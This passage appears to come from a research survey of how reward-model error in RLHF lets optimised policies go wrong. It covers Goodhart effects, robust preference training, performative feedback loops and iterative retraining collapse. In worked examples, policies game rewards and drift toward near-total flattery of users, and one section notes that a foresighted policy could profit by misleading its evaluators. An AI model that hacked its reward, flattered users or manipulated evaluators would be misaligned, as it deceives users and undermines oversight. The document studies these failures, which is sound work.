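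Such an exploit doesn't need heavy tails. The score in the earlier amplification example was bounded, so it had no heavy tails, yet falsely approved responses still reached 95.7% of the output. The error there was attached to bad responses, so it depended on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under heavy optimisation, even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

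El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved separately that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and a goal decides whether optimising the measure can backfire. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, then dropped the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A developer can also remove heavy tails by capping the score, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards is penalised no more for an enormous loss than for one that just reaches the cap.

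### A small average error on the training data

Developers routinely test reward models on held-out comparisons, but a low average error there does not guarantee a good policy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes an "objective mismatch" in which developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but then use it to produce a policy. Fluri and colleagues study when a small expected error still permits large regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

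A short calculation shows why both outcomes are possible. Let a be the average size of the error in r̂ over the training responses to a prompt, and suppose every possible response makes up at least a share q of them. Then no single error can exceed a/q, and a policy that always gives the response with the highest r̂ falls short of the best policy by at most 2a/q. With a = 0.001 and q = 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

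This guarantee is useless for long texts. If a language model gives each word of a 100-word reply a probability of 0.2, the whole reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and the average error would have to be even smaller. For any fixed *a* above zero, there is a distribution in which a worthless response makes up a share *a* of the data and the reward model overrates it by slightly more than 1. The average error is then about *a*, but a policy that maximises the score produces only the worthless response.

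A more accurate reward model can therefore produce a worse policy. Suppose one model wrongly ranks a worthless response first. If that response makes up 0.1% of the data, the model misranks about 0.2% of random pairs. A second model misranks 10% of pairs because it places a good response worth 0.98 above one worth 1. Maximising the first model's score loses the whole reward, while maximising the second's loses only 0.02.

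A KL penalty helps only to the extent given by the amplification bound. The developer also needs to measure the average error against the true reward. Held-out labels from the same evaluators are not enough for this, because they contain the evaluators' shared mistakes.

### A margin of error for every comparison

The average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the evaluator's preference probability is within ρ of an ideal evaluator's on every pair of responses. The learner then trains against the worst evaluator within that margin, on pairs drawn from its own policy.

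Finding the worst evaluator is easy because of a property of the logistic loss. For a pair of responses, let h be the amount by which the policy has changed their log-odds relative to the reference policy. A label that agrees with the change costs −log σ(βh), and one that disagrees costs −log σ(−βh). The two costs differ by exactly βh, so shifting the preference probability by ρ can add at most ρβ|h|. The robust objective is the ordinary loss plus

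ρβ · (average of |h| over pairs drawn from the policy)

If the policy has raised the probability of one response relative to another by a factor of 100, |h| is 4.6. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.075, that pair adds 0.035 to the penalty.

For a single pair with fixed sampling, the penalty effectively moves the observed preference up to 7.5 percentage points toward 50%. The learner treats an observed 90% as 82.5% and ignores any preference between 42.5% and 57.5%. This protects against small biases, but a bad response that evaluators approve by a wide margin still becomes more common. In the earlier experiment, the robust policy began to outperform the ordinary one once the test evaluator had moved about 23% of the way from the ideal evaluator to the worst one.

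The convergence result is also weaker than a bound on regret. The objective is not convex, because changing the policy also changes which pairs enter the average. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to a policy that small adjustments would barely improve, but that policy may still be far from the best one. The tolerance applies to the squared size of the remaining slope, and halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof also requires a finite set of responses and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation.

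### Data that respond to the policy

Performative prediction does not assume a fixed clean distribution. Instead, a *distribution map* specifies the data that would result from deploying each possible model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. A stable model is the best fit to the data it generates, while an optimal model performs best when its own effect on the data is taken into account.

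The two can differ, as a small example shows. Suppose half of the reference policy's replies are flattering. Honest replies always earn a rating of 0, and flattering ones earn f − 0.5, where f is the share of flattering replies that users have recently received. Users thus come to like flattery by getting more of it. If the developer restarts from the reference policy in each round and trains on the latest ratings with β = 0.1, the next share is

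σ((f − 0.5)/0.1)

If flattery starts at 60%, it rises to 73%, then 91%, then 98%, and settles at 99.3%. If it starts at 40%, it settles at 0.7%. Both endpoints are stable, and retraining at either one appears to confirm that the policy suits its users.

A learner that predicts the change in users' tastes flatters even more often. It maximises f(f − 0.5) minus the KL penalty, so it flatters in all but about three replies in ten million. This policy is technically optimal because the objective counts the ratings users give after their tastes have changed. As with Bob's conspiracy theories, the mathematics does not determine which ratings reflect the true reward.

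A KL penalty with β above 0.25 removes the extremes, and every starting point in the example then leads to a share of 50%. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar general result for policies that change both rewards and transitions. If rewards and transitions respond smoothly to how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, repeated optimisation with suitable regularisation converges to a stable policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can check whether a model is stable using only that model and its own data, whereas showing that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce.

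*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to human choices. In each round, users pick one of K outputs, following an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to several options. The developer retrains the model on these picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. If the developer uses no other data, any single output can become an equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it. Small advantages compound quickly, so when users choose from many options, a constant reward advantage of 0.1 can multiply an output's odds by 148 in 50 rounds.

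Mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to one equilibrium from every starting point. The proof may require a great deal of it, however. Wei, Xie and colleagues bound how strongly one round's output can react to the previous round's by the synthetic share of the data times

2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ))

where τ measures how sharply users discriminate between outputs. At τ = 1 this factor is 139, so the bound guarantees convergence only if less than 0.7% of the data come from the model. Even for users who choose almost at random, the limit is about 17%. These are sufficient conditions, and smaller amounts of reference data may work in practice. The model contains no true reward, so having a single equilibrium does not make it a good one.

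Training can fail to converge when the developer updates too aggressively on the policy's own outputs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that such training can oscillate when preferences are circular and collapse onto extreme policies when they are strongly ordered.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a developer who keeps retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses. Changing the policy affects its present score and also the data that will shape the next reward model. Standard training ignores the second effect. For a reward model fitted by squared error, including it adds a term to each response's score that is proportional to

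label − current score

multiplied by how strongly that response moves the scores of the policy's output as a whole. A response that scores 0.9 but would receive a label of 0.1 typically earns a penalty, because retraining will expose it. Without the term, the policy exploits gaps in the reward model and retraining can reinforce them. In small neural networks, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Adding an approximation of the term prevented the collapse in simulations and in tests with Llama-3.2-1B.

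The derivation assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit and that labels reflect the true reward. If evaluators also rate the bad response at 0.9, the label equals the score and the penalty disappears. The method therefore corrects reward-model error but not evaluator error. Gauthier and colleagues also note that responses receive a bonus if they push the reward model to overestimate them, so a policy with foresight could gain by misleading evaluators whose labels it can influence.

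### What a developer could measure beforehand

| Restriction | What the developer must know | Can it be measured without trusted judgments? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on certain prompts | Which prompts, and the direction of the bias | No |
| Light-tailed, independent error | The error's tail and its relation to true reward | Only the tail of the score |
| Small average error | The error, and how rare each response is | Only the rarity |
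| Margin ρ on every comparison | The largest error on any pair | No |
| Data that respond smoothly | How strongly the data respond | Partly, from repeated deployments |

Trusted judgments would help with the first three but not much with the fourth. If an expert audits 3,000 random comparisons and finds no serious error, the developer can be 95% confident that serious errors affect less than 0.1% of comparisons like those. But the audit doesn't limit how bad the worst error could be. Li and colleagues accept that the actual error is unknown in practice and treat ρ as a setting to tune.

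The strength of the data's response is easier to estimate. In the simplest case, each retrained value is a constant plus s times the previous one, where s is that strength. If a model's estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.65, the second step is half the first, so s = 0.5 and the estimate will settle at 0.70. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that two consecutive updates identify the strength in a least-squares model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating it as a key step towards confidence regions, and applies its methods to language models that train on their own output.

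Lee and Zrnic (2026) emphasise in *Partially Performative Prediction* that real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A rise in approval after an update could come from the update or from a new group of users. Randomly assigning users to the old or the updated version over the same period would separate the two causes, but few outside researchers can do this. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias* (2026) used controlled feedback because preference data from production systems were inaccessible. Even a company with those data would learn only how its policy changes people's ratings. To find out whether the new ratings are wrong, it would also need a judgment the policy had not influenced.
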